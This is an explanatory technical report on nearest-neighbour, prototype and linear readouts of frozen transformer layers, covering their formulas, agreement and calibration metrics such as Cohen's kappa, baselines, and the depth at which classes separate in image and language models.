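# Nearest-neighbour and prototype readouts of intermediate transformer layers

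## What is a readout of an intermediate layer?

A readout of an intermediate layer is a simple rule that takes the numbers a neural network holds partway through its computation and turns them into a predicted class. For example, a twelve-layer network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories gives its answer only after the last layer. To find out how far the sorting has come by the sixth layer, a researcher can copy the numbers there, without changing the network, and check whether a simple classifier can already predict the category from them. This report mainly covers two such classifiers. The nearest-neighbour readout finds the stored examples most similar to the new input and takes a vote among their labels. The prototype readout averages the stored examples of each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the new input. Researchers usually compare both with the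 linear readout, which needs some training, but very little compared with the network itself.

The networks are transformers, the design behind today's large language models and many systems for images and tables.

### Tokens, layers and representations

A transformer first splits its input into tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. In an image, it is a small square. The models in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which were trained on photographs, split a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and add a "class token" to gather information from the whole picture. Models for tables differ in what they treat as a token. Among those studied in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), one makes every cell a token and another compresses each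 row into a single token. Whatever the input, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The smaller of Caron and colleagues' models uses 384 numbers per token.

A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer starts with attention, which gives each token a set of positive weights, summing to one, over the tokens it can draw on. The layer averages information from those tokens using these weights and adds the result to the token's own vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately and adds its result as well.

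The adding matters. A layer does not replace a token's vector; it computes an update and adds it on:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \text{update}^{(l)}$$

Let $h^{(l)}$ be the vector after $l$ layers. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The vector therefore has the same number of dimensions at every depth, so the same readout method works at any layer. What an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a component called the head converts the final vector into a score for each class, and the model outputs the class with the highest score.

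The representation of an input, token or table row at a given layer is the vector that the model has computed for it after that layer. A vector of 384 numbers gives a point in a 384-dimensional space, just as two coordinates give a point on a map. If photographs of cats occupy one region of that space at layer six and photographs of dogs occupy another, a rule that only measures distances can tell them apart.

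A researcher has to decide which token's vector to read. For images, it is often the class token. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) treated word prediction as a choice among 320 classes. They read the vector of the token just before the predicted word in models that predict the next word, and the vector at the blank in models that fill in a blank.

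The model stays frozen throughout, meaning its weights don't change. The researcher runs the labelled examples through it once and stores their vectors from the chosen layer with their labels. For a new input, the researcher takes the vector from the same layer and applies the rule to it, using only the stored vectors and labels. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares such readouts to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without disturbing it.

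A layer cannot add information about the input, since everything it works on came from the input. So if a readout does better at layer six than at layer two, the later layer holds the information about the class in a form that a simple rule can use more easily, but it does not hold more of it. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion and a printout of the raw data behind it. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help somebody standing in front of the lion.

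### Three rules and two distances

Write $h$ for the representation of the new input, the query, and $h_1, \dots, h_n$ for the stored representations, with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Both the nearest-neighbour and the prototype readout need a measure of closeness, and two are common. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\|h - g\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (h_j - g_j)^2}$$

Cosine distance ignores how long the vectors are and compares only their directions. It equals one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

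$$1 - \cos(h, g) = 1 - \frac{h \cdot g}{\|h\|\,\|g\|}$$

The dot product $h \cdot g$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If every vector has length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order. Otherwise the rankings can differ, so the choice of measure can change what a readout finds.

**Nearest neighbours.** The plain version finds the $k$ stored examples closest to the query, a set $N_k(h)$, and picks the class with the most members among them:

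$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i \in N_k(h)} \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A common refinement gives closer neighbours a bigger say. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, weighted each vote by the neighbour's cosine similarity $s_i$ to the query:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i \in N_k(h)} e^{s_i/\tau}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

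They set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.07 and $k$ to 200. Caron and colleagues used the same formula to evaluate DINO, their method for training image models without labels. They kept the temperature at 0.07 without tuning it and found that $k = 20$ gave the best accuracy across their runs.

The temperature controls how steeply a neighbour's vote loses weight as its similarity to the query falls. At 0.07, a neighbour almost identical to the query counts roughly six times as much as one 30 degrees away, according to *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (2019). At the same temperature, one neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 outweighs four with a similarity of 0.8, although the four would win an unweighted vote.

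This simple rule classifies well when the representations suit it. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, the weighted vote on the final representation of a small DINO model reached 74.5 percent accuracy, compared with 77.0 percent for a trained linear readout of the same model.

**The linear readout.** This rule gives each class $c$ a weight vector $w_c$ and a single number $b_c$, the bias, and picks the class with the highest score:

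$$\text{score}_c(h) = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the errors on the labelled examples. The usual method is logistic regression, which converts the scores into probabilities and raises the probability of the correct label. This problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the best solution. Researchers still have to choose the training settings. Biloš and colleagues used a standard penalty on large weights, while Caron and colleagues trained for 100 passes over ImageNet and tried several learning rates for each model. With 384 numbers per representation and a thousand classes, a linear readout has 385,000 weights and biases to train.

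**Prototypes.** The prototype of class $c$ is the average of its $n_c$ labelled representations:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} h_i$$

The readout assigns the query to the class with the smallest $\|h - \mu_c\|$. It looks like a different sort of rule from the linear readout. Expanding the squared distance reveals that it is a special case:

$$\|h - \mu_c\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\,\mu_c \cdot h + \|\mu_c\|^2$$

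The term $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every class, so it has no influence on which class comes out nearest. Drop it and divide the rest by −2, which turns the smallest distance into the largest score. What remains is

$$\text{score}_c(h) = \mu_c \cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_c\|^2$$

This is a linear readout in which each class's weights are its mean and its bias is minus half the mean's squared length. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) gives the same derivation with weights and bias twice as large, which does not change the ranking of the classes. The cosine version is also linear. Dividing by the length of the query $h$ affects all classes equally, so the classes can be ranked by the dot product of $h$ with each class mean scaled to length one, with no bias. Avidan and colleagues use this form.

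The prototype readout and the linear readout both separate two classes with a flat boundary, but their weights are computed differently. A linear readout is trained to reduce errors, so its weights for each class also depend on where the other classes lie. Each prototype is an average that depends only on the examples of its own class. Biloš and colleagues call the prototype rule parameter-free. That is fair if a parameter means something to tune, though the rule stores as many weights as a linear readout and needs labels to compute them.

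### An example with two clusters

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, so we can plot it as a point. Class A is the handwritten digit seven. Some people write it with a crossbar and some without, so its examples form two tight clusters of equal size, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Class B, some other digit, forms one cluster centred at (0, 1). The query is a seven at (3, 0.6), just above the right-hand cluster of sevens.

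The average of class A is (0, 0), although no seven lies there. Its squared distance from the query is 3² + 0.6² = 9.36. The average of class B is (0, 1), at a squared distance of 3² + 0.4² = 9.16, so the prototype readout assigns the query to B. The nearest-neighbour readout assigns it to A, because the nearest stored example is a seven at a squared distance of only 0.36.

In linear form, the rule gives class A a score of 0 everywhere, because its mean is the origin, and gives class B a score equal to the query's height minus 0.5. The boundary is therefore a horizontal line at height 0.5, so the rule mistakenly ignores left-right position, which visibly separates the classes. A trained linear readout is slightly more flexible. If the labelled sevens scatter up to a height of 0.6, training can raise the line to 0.8 and classify everything correctly, whereas the class averages keep it at 0.5.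 If class B moves down to (0, 0), between the two groups of sevens, the class averages coincide and no straight line can separate the classes, but the nearest-neighbour readout still works.

A nearest-neighbour vote can also go wrong when $k$ is larger than the number of stored examples near the query. Suppose class B is back at (0, 1), the right-hand cluster contains only five stored sevens, and $k$ is 20. The vote includes those five sevens and 15 examples of class B, because the other sevens are twice as far away, so class B wins. Weighting votes by similarity fixes this case, because class B lies in a very different direction from the query and its votes count for almost nothing. But the general problem remains, and *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* warns that when $k$ is too large, the most populous classes dominate the vote despite the weighting.

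A nearest-neighbour readout needs local purity, meaning that most of the $k$ examples around a query must share its class, but the class can form any number of separate patches. A prototype readout needs each class to form one compact cluster with its average inside. Snell and colleagues show that, with squared Euclidean distance, the prototype rule is the right one for classes that are equally common and form round clouds of the same spread. Training a network to classify can push representations towards this arrangement, which researchers call neural collapse. For classes that fall into several groups, Mensink and colleagues proposed in 2013 using several prototypes per class. With one prototype for each cluster of sevens, the query above goes to class A. This method requires dividing each class into groups before averaging.

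One advantage of averaging is that a few mislabelled examples near the query hardly move the mean of a large class, though they can change the outcome of a vote among the query's neighbours.

### Where the method came from

Mensink and colleagues studied nearest-class-mean classifiers for images because adding a new class only requires computing one more average. Snell and colleagues built the nearest-class-mean rule into training. Their prototypical networks learn representations in which examples cluster around their class mean, so the network can recognise a new class from as few as one or five examples. With a readout, the researcher instead takes a network that has already been trained, usually for some other purpose, and tests whether the rule works on it.

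Alain and Bengio did the most to establish the practice of examining a network layer by layer. They fitted a separate linear classifier, which they called a probe, to the output of each layer of several image networks, and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. Language researchers quickly adopted probes to look for properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019.

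In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) use neighbours instead of trained weights. At each layer, their method finds the 75 training examples whose representations are most similar to that of a new input. For each candidate label, it counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label, and compares this count with the counts for a separate set of labelled examples. It then predicts the label with the most support. On three image datasets, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the network's own; on house numbers, for instance, it was 90.9 percent, against the network's 90.6. Papernot and McDaniel mainly wanted the method to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data, including images that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake. They preferred neighbours to linear classifiers because neighbours tie a prediction to particular training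 examples, which a person can look at.

Later work used the same method to study the network itself. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) took a vote among 30 neighbours after successive layers and recorded from which layer onwards the vote matched the network's final prediction. None of these early studies used transformers, but the rules need only vectors and labels, so they apply to transformers unchanged.

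### Why use such a weak classifier?

A stronger classifier would usually score higher, but the score might come from what the classifier itself has learned to compute. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a sufficiently flexible classifier with enough examples can learn any task from a representation that preserves the input. In the extreme case, a researcher could train a second deep network on the raw pixels, reach excellent accuracy, and learn nothing about the first network.

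Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure this danger. They trained classifiers on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, to label each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag that it kept wherever it occurred, so a classifier could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A linear readout reached 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its extra flexibility mainly helped it memorise.

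Judging by the 71.2 figure, even the linear readout can memorise a good deal, though prototypes can memorise far less. Avidan and colleagues note that a linear readout can fit arbitrary labels on its own training examples whenever the points are separable, whereas a prototype readout stays near chance on shuffled labels. This is because the average of a random handful of examples lies close to the average of all of them, so after shuffling, the prototypes nearly coincide and carry no information about the labels.

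This argument applies to nearest neighbours only with qualification. A nearest-neighbour readout has no training phase, but it keeps every labelled example. It could do quite well on Hewitt and Liang's control task, since other occurrences of the same word probably lie nearby and carry the same random tag. Caron and colleagues adopted it for more practical reasons. Their results with linear readouts varied considerably with settings such as the learning rate, while the neighbour vote needed one pass over the data and hardly any tuning. Wu and colleagues had a more principled reason. A model trained for one purpose may not arrange the classes of another so that flat boundaries separate them, and a vote among neighbours does not require such boundaries.

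*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the preference for classifiers that memorise badly is artificial, and that a more complex classifier is less likely to mislead researchers about what a model has learned because it is more accurate. This objection to weak classifiers is sound if the aim is to find out whether a representation contains some information in any form, because a simple classifier misses whatever its rule cannot express. Nearest-neighbour and prototype readouts have the narrower aim of testing whether the classes are already separated in the representation space. A classifier powerful enough to rearrange that space could not test this, because it might separate the classes itself.

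Even simple readouts need a baseline. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports each probe's score next to that of a control probe, following Hewitt and Liang. Biloš and colleagues repeat every linear readout on a copy of the model with random weights. Alain and Bengio's earlier experiment with handwritten digits justifies this precaution. Before any training, their network's random layers already reduced the error of a linear readout from 8 percent to 2 percent.

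## How is a readout compared with the model's final output?

Researchers score a readout by its accuracy, the share of test inputs on which its prediction matches the true label, and by its agreement, the share on which its prediction matches the model's final output. The two scores can differ because models make mistakes. If a model classifies a photograph of a wolf as a husky, a readout that predicts "wolf" matches the true label but not the model's output.

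High accuracy means that a simple rule can already separate the classes at that layer. Agreement with the model's final output indicates whether the rule could stand in for the model. Agreement is also easier to measure, because it requires true labels only for the stored examples, not the test inputs.

### What two equal accuracies leave open

A readout can be as accurate as the model and still give different answers on some inputs. Suppose a task has two classes, and the model and the readout are each right on 86 of 100 test inputs. If both fail on the same 14 inputs, they agree on all 100, because there is only one wrong answer to give. If the readout's 14 errors all fall on inputs that the model gets right, they disagree on 28 inputs and agree on 72. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares language models with their compressed versions, gives general limits for the share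 of inputs that both get right. This share is at least the sum of the two accuracies minus one and at most the smaller accuracy, so here it lies between 72 and 86 percent.

A useful reference point between the extremes is the agreement that would arise if the two made their errors independently. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculate it from the accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ by adding the chance that both are right to the chance that both are wrong:

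$$p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2) = 0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.76$$

In this case, the readout and the model would agree on 76 percent of inputs even if their errors were independent. Averaging over several datasets can raise this figure further. If both are right on every input of one dataset and on 72 percent of another, their average accuracy is still 86 percent, but independent errors would give an average agreement of about 80 percent.

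Unequal accuracies limit how often a readout can agree with the model. A readout that is right on 60 percent of inputs can agree with an 86 percent accurate model on at most 74 percent of them. When agreement rises from layer to layer, part of the rise may therefore just reflect the readout's increasing accuracy. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to place the observed disagreement on a scale between the smallest and largest values that the two error rates allow. If both accuracies are 86 percent, those limits are 0 and 28 percent, so a disagreement of 6.4 percent is 23 percent of the way from the smallest value to the largest.

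### Agreement on the model's errors

Any accurate readout will mostly agree with the model on inputs that the model gets right, so the model's errors are a sharper test. If agreement in the two-class example is 93.6 percent, the readout and the model disagree on 6.4 of every 100 inputs. Because their accuracies are equal, each is right on half of those. The readout is therefore right on 3.2 of the model's 14 errors and repeats the other 10.8, or 77 percent of the errors. A readout whose errors were independent of the model's would repeat only 14 percent.

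With more than two classes, a readout repeats a model's error only when it chooses the same wrong class. Published averages often give a lower bound on how often this happens. Biloš and colleagues tested TabICLv2, a transformer that classifies the rows of a table, on 49 datasets. On average, the model was right on 86.4 percent of rows. A vote among the five nearest neighbours in its last layer was right on 85.6 percent and agreed with the model on 93.6 percent. Both can be right on at most 85.6 percent of rows, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 8 percent. The readout therefore repeated at least about 59 percent of the model's errors.

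An agreement rate depends heavily on which inputs it covers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of language models on questions from HELM, a collection of benchmarks. Two models in a typical pair from different companies gave the same answer to about 69 percent of all questions, 60 percent of those both got wrong, and 24 percent of those at least one got wrong.

The 60 percent also shows that some wrong answers are easy to choose, since separately built models choose them too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the wrong answers of all the other models to estimate, for each question, how often two wrong answers would match. The same correction would suit readouts, but even with it, shared errors don't establish a shared method. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors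 as necessary but not sufficient for that conclusion, and give the example of the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort, which take different steps but always return the same list.

### Cohen's kappa

The most common correction for chance is Cohen's kappa, which comes from research on how far two human raters agree. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two predictors would reach if each picked classes at random, in the proportions in which it actually uses them:

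$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c q_1(c)\, q_2(c)$$

Here $q_1(c)$ and $q_2(c)$ are the shares of inputs that the two predictors assign to class $c$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

When two predictors agree on 93.6 percent of inputs in a two-class task, kappa depends on how often they choose each class. If both choose each class half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.436/0.5, or about 0.87. If both choose one class 90 percent of the time, $p_e$ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is 0.116/0.18, or about 0.64. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if the second predictor copies the first one's answer with some probability, and otherwise draws a class at random in the same proportions, kappa equals the copying probability. A readout that drew its other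 answers this way would reach 93.6 percent agreement by copying about 87 percent of the model's answers on the balanced task, or about 64 percent on the 90/10 task.

The agreement needed to reach a given kappa depends on the number of classes and how often each is predicted. Biloš and colleagues require a readout to have a kappa of 0.8. That takes 82 percent agreement on ten balanced classes, 90 percent on two balanced classes, and more than 96 percent when both predictors choose one class 90 percent of the time.

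Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, which the medical statistics literature calls a paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces this to tasks in which one outcome dominates. Two skilled raters may assign most cases to one class because most cases belong there, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that kappa cannot distinguish this skill from a habit of guessing the common class. A low kappa on such a task is therefore ambiguous, and a reader also needs the raw agreement and the share of cases in each class.

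On balanced data, kappa can instead be well above zero just because both predictors are usually right. Two predictors that are each 86 percent accurate, with independent errors, agree on 76 percent of inputs, which gives a kappa of 0.52 on two balanced classes. Geirhos and colleagues avoid this by applying kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong, using the agreement expected from independent errors (here 76 percent) as the chance level. They call the result error consistency. For the two-class example with 93.6 percent agreement, it is about 0.73, compared with 0.87 for kappa on balanced classes. Klein and colleagues warn that error consistency still depends on the predictors' accuracies. It can't be high when the accuracies differ widely, and it is always zero when exactly one predictor is perfect.

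All these figures are noisy on small test sets. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 test inputs, the 95 percent confidence interval for error consistency was about 0.2 wide. They recommend resampling the test inputs many times with replacement and reporting the spread of the results. This advice matters a good deal for tables. Biloš and colleagues hold out a fifth of each table for testing. The iris dataset has 150 rows, so that leaves 30 for testing, and a single row shifts agreement by more than three percentage points. They reduce the noise by averaging over several random splits.

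### Mismatch and neighbourhood overlap

Some papers use other names for agreement or measure something close to it. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, define the nearest-class-centre mismatch of layer $l$ as the share of inputs for which the nearest prototype and the final output give different classes:

$$\Lambda^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i \neq \arg\min_c \|h_i^{(l)} - \mu_c^{(l)}\|\right]$$

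where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's final output for input $i$. It equals one minus the agreement of the prototype readout. Ben-Shaul and Dekel compute it for image networks and for the language transformer BERT, once on the training inputs and once on test inputs, with prototypes from the training inputs in both cases. The difference is important. Once a network classifies all its training inputs correctly, its output there is the true label, so the training mismatch is simply the readout's error rate. Only on inputs that the model sometimes gets wrong does mismatch measure anything beyond accuracy.

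Agreement with the final output can also be measured for a single input. For each input, Baldock and colleagues recorded the layer from which the neighbour vote matches the final output, called the input's prediction depth.

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, look at the neighbours themselves instead of their vote. Their neighbourhood overlap between layers $l$ and $m$ is the average fraction of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both:

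$$\chi^{l,m} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|N_k^l(i) \cap N_k^m(i)|}{k}$$

If $m$ is the output layer, the overlap measures how closely the arrangement of inputs in layer $l$ matches the final one. A second version, the overlap with the labels, is the average fraction of an input's neighbours that share its class. Doimo and colleagues used both to find a sharp transition in the late layers of image networks.

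Neither version of the overlap can replace the score of a neighbour readout. If every input has 11 neighbours of its own class among 20, the overlap with the labels is only 0.55, but an unweighted vote is right every time. The overlap with the output layer can be lower still. Doimo and colleagues used 300 images per class and 30 neighbours. If two layers both separate the classes perfectly but arrange the images within each class in unrelated ways, each image's 30 neighbours in either layer come from the 299 others of its class. The overlap between the layers is then only about 0.10, although their neighbour votes agree on every image.

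### Same classes, different probabilities

A model's final output usually comes with a probability for each class, and a readout can match the classes without matching the probabilities. Comparing them first requires turning the readout's result into probabilities. For a neighbour vote, the share of votes will do. For the prototype readout, Biloš and colleagues convert the distance $d_c$ to each prototype with the softmax function:

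$$p_c = \frac{e^{-d_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-d_{c'}}}$$

One common comparison is the Pearson correlation between the readout's probabilities and the model's. It is 1 when plotting one set against the other gives a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope or height. Suppose that for three inputs the model gives class A probabilities of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.15, and the readout gives 0.59, 0.55 and 0.43. The predicted classes match and the correlation is 1, but the readout's probabilities are all close to 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues reject correlation as a measure of agreement.

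Biloš and colleagues use correlation as one of four tests for a surrogate rule, a simple rule proposed as a stand-in for the model. The correlation must reach 0.85, the rule's accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's, kappa must reach 0.8, and the match must hold under an intervention on the model's inner workings. The prototype readout passes all four tests for every released version of TabICL. However, it does badly at getting the level of the probabilities right, which none of the tests measures.

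The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Confidence is the probability that a predictor gives to the class it picks. A well-calibrated predictor is right on about 80 percent of the inputs for which its confidence is 0.8. To measure the error, Biloš and colleagues sorted the predictions into 15 bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. The error was 0.047 for the first version of TabICL and 0.416 for the prototype readout of its last layer, although their accuracies were close, at 85.2 and 82.8 percent. A neighbour vote at the same layer had an error of 0.135.

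Most of the prototype readout's error must come from underconfidence. It is wrong on only 17 percent of rows, so even complete confidence on every row would produce an error of just 0.17. The likely cause is the formula, which gives the nearer class a probability of only 0.62 when two prototypes are at distances of 10 and 10.5. Multiplying all distances by ten would raise that to 0.99 and leave the predicted class unchanged. Without such scaling, the prototype rule reproduces TabICL's predicted classes but not its confidence. A scaling factor fitted to the data might close much of the gap.

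### Which baselines should accompany a score?

The simplest baseline for any readout is a rule that always predicts the most common class. On the 24 two-class datasets of Biloš and colleagues, this rule is right on 68 percent of rows on average, and on 93 percent in the most imbalanced dataset. A readout has to beat this rule before its accuracy can reflect anything but class frequencies. Biloš and colleagues add that 85 percent agreement on a nearly trivial two-class problem is much less informative than the same figure on ten balanced classes, where the constant rule is right about a tenth of the time.

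Running the same readout on the raw inputs, such as pixels or table columns, shows whether the classes were separated before the model did anything. On tables, a neighbour vote on the raw columns agrees with the model surprisingly often. Raw text has no natural distances, so the readout can use the vectors that enter the first layer instead.

A readout of a layer can be more accurate than a readout of the raw inputs even if the model has learned nothing useful, because layers with random weights also mix and stretch the data. Alain and Bengio's untrained network made handwritten digits easier to classify this way. A randomly initialised copy of the model has the same architecture and number of dimensions, so any advantage the trained model has over it comes from training.

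Shuffling the labels keeps the class frequencies and the representations but breaks the link between labels and representations. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how high a score can get without that link. Biloš and colleagues did this 1,000 times per dataset when comparing TabPFNv2, another tabular model, with an attention vote, which adds up the labels of the table's labelled rows, weighted by the new row's attention to each. On a dataset about bank customers with 88 percent of rows in one class, the vote's probabilities correlated with the model's at 0.976, but this was only 1.5 standard deviations above the average for shuffled data. On a four-class dataset about cars, the correlation was lower, at 0.913, but it was 13.5 standard deviations above the shuffled average, which is much stronger evidence that the vote tracks the model.

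## At what depth do classes separate in image and language models?

The depth at which classes separate varies between models. Simple readouts usually work best at or near the last layer in networks trained on class labels, but tend to work best somewhere in the middle of models trained to reconstruct their input. When language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, their representations separate the classes fairly early, many layers before those representations would yield the right answer word.

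These studies measure class separation in different ways. Some report the accuracy of a neighbour vote, others report neighbourhood overlap, and several of the language-model studies use a trained linear readout. Comparing layers within one study is therefore much safer than comparing results across studies.

### Networks trained on class labels

Classes separate particularly abruptly in ResNet152, which is not a transformer but a convolutional network, combining neighbouring pixels through small filters instead of using attention. Doimo and colleagues ran 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes through it. Up to layer 142, no more than about 10 percent of an image's 30 nearest neighbours shared its class. Within the last ten layers, the figure rose to 72 percent. The same late jump occurred in five other convolutional networks of different depths.

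Individual images vary a good deal around the average. At layer 142, most images still had almost no neighbours of their own class, while a few had many. At layer 151, some images had only neighbours of their own class, while others still had mixed neighbourhoods. A neighbour vote might improve at an earlier layer than the overlap does, since three neighbours of the correct class out of 30 can win if the other 27 are scattered over many classes.

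Neighbourhoods in the middle of the network are poor partly because a few images are close to nearly everything. At layer 34, one image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 photographs. These "hubs" are mostly simple pictures, such as a dot or a blob on a plain background. When most inputs have the same neighbours, a nearest-neighbour vote cannot separate the classes.

Broad categories separate before narrow ones. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a thesis completed in 2022, describes two large clusters at layer 97 of ResNet152, one of animals and one of objects. Clusters for individual classes appear only from around layer 140. A readout could therefore probably distinguish animals from objects some 40 layers before it could identify the animal. The thesis found a similar order in a vision transformer, where the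 change was more gradual and clusters already appeared in the middle of the network.

The difficulty of the data also matters. Ben-Shaul and Dekel trained ResNet18, a smaller convolutional network, on three datasets with ten classes each. They classified each test image by its nearest class mean after each of the network's four groups of layers, and again after the averaging step that follows them. The table shows the percentage of test images for which this class differed from the network's final output.

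| Measured after | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 15.6 | 26.4 | 52.9 |
| Group 2 | 10.1 | 21.2 | 40.8 |
| Group 3 | 4.0 | 16.6 | 25.6 |
| Group 4 | 0.3 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Averaging | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The architecture and the number of classes are the same in every column, so the differences come from the data. After the first group, the nearest class mean already matches the output on 84 percent of digit images, compared with 47 percent of photographs. Some of the digits' early advantage must already be present in the pixels, as in Alain and Bengio's experiment with digits.

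In other tasks, distances between raw inputs are hardly any use for telling classes apart, so the network has to do nearly all of the separating. *Is Class Signal Clustered or Routed* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) studies an unusual example. For each photograph, the system trains a small network to return the colour at any given position, so that the network's weights encode the picture. A transformer then classifies the photograph from those weights. A vote among the five nearest neighbours classified 21 to 29 percent of images correctly using the weights as the transformer receives them, and 52 to 56 percent using the output of the transformer's ninth layer. The ranges cover different versions of the system that produces the weights. For six of these versions, the complete classifier was right on 59 to 63 percent of images.

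Guo and colleagues also tried to make classes separate earlier by adding a training term that pulls the weights of same-class images together. Averaged over one family of models, the readout at the input improved from 23.8 to 25.7 percent, but the classifier fell from 61.7 to 59.2 percent. Tighter classes at the input evidently don't guarantee a better classifier. The improvement at the input was also not very robust. In a matched comparison across random seeds, it was small and its sign depended on where they measured it. The late readout changed more consistently, falling by 4.7 points at layer nine in the same comparison, while the classifier fell by 3.3.

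### The training objective

Vision transformers offer a better test of what training does because researchers have trained the same architecture in many ways. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared six 12-layer models with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. At every layer, they predicted an image's ImageNet category by a vote among the 20 training images whose class-token representations were nearest to its own.

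One model learned from class labels, and CLIP learned to match images with their captions. DINO and MoCo learned without labels, roughly by recognising altered views of the same image. MAE and BEiT learned to fill in hidden parts of an image. The last column of the table covers a different task, in which the model must find the point in a second image that corresponds to a marked point in the first, such as the same part of another animal.

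| Model | Trained on | Best neighbour-vote accuracy | Best layer | Best layer for matching points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Class labels | 83.8% | 12 | 9 |
| CLIP | Captions | 75.8% | 12 | 8 |
| DINO | Altered views | 76.1% | 12 | 9 |
| MoCo | Altered views | 71.6% | 12 | 9 |
| MAE | Hidden patches | 45.2% | 12 | 11 |
| BEiT | Hidden patches | 26.8% | 8 | 8 |

Five of the six models do best on ImageNet at the last layer. The accuracy of the supervised model and CLIP rises sharply in the last few layers, whereas DINO and MoCo separate the categories earlier. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training objective, because the models also differ in their training data. The supervised model, for instance, first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with many more categories.

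Comparing MAE with BEiT is more informative, since both learn by reconstruction. MAE reconstructs images with a separate decoder, which researchers discard after training. BEiT has no separate decoder, so reconstruction happens in its own last layers. BEiT's nearest-neighbour accuracy peaks at layer 8 and then declines, while MAE's is highest at layer 12. Walmer and colleagues attribute BEiT's decline to this built-in decoding. Their explanation is convincing, because recovering the appearance of a hidden patch requires details that vary a great deal between pictures of the same class.

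If this is right, other models that reconstruct their input should also separate classes best in their middle layers. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found this in image GPT, a transformer that treats a picture as a sequence of colours and predicts each one from those before it. They averaged each picture's token vectors at every layer and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the results, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the data without losing much.

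In the three sizes of image GPT, the intrinsic dimension rises to between 25 and 32 in the early layers, drops to a low point of about 22 some 30 to 40 percent of the way through the network, and returns to near its input value by the output. Images of the same class are closest together around the low point. Valeriani and colleagues read this as the model expanding the data, compressing it while keeping the abstract content, and then restoring the detail needed to predict individual colours. ESM-2, a model that fills in missing parts of protein sequences, shows a similar pattern. Its intrinsic dimension settles at only 5 to 7 for more than half of the layers, and related proteins are neighbours in those layers.

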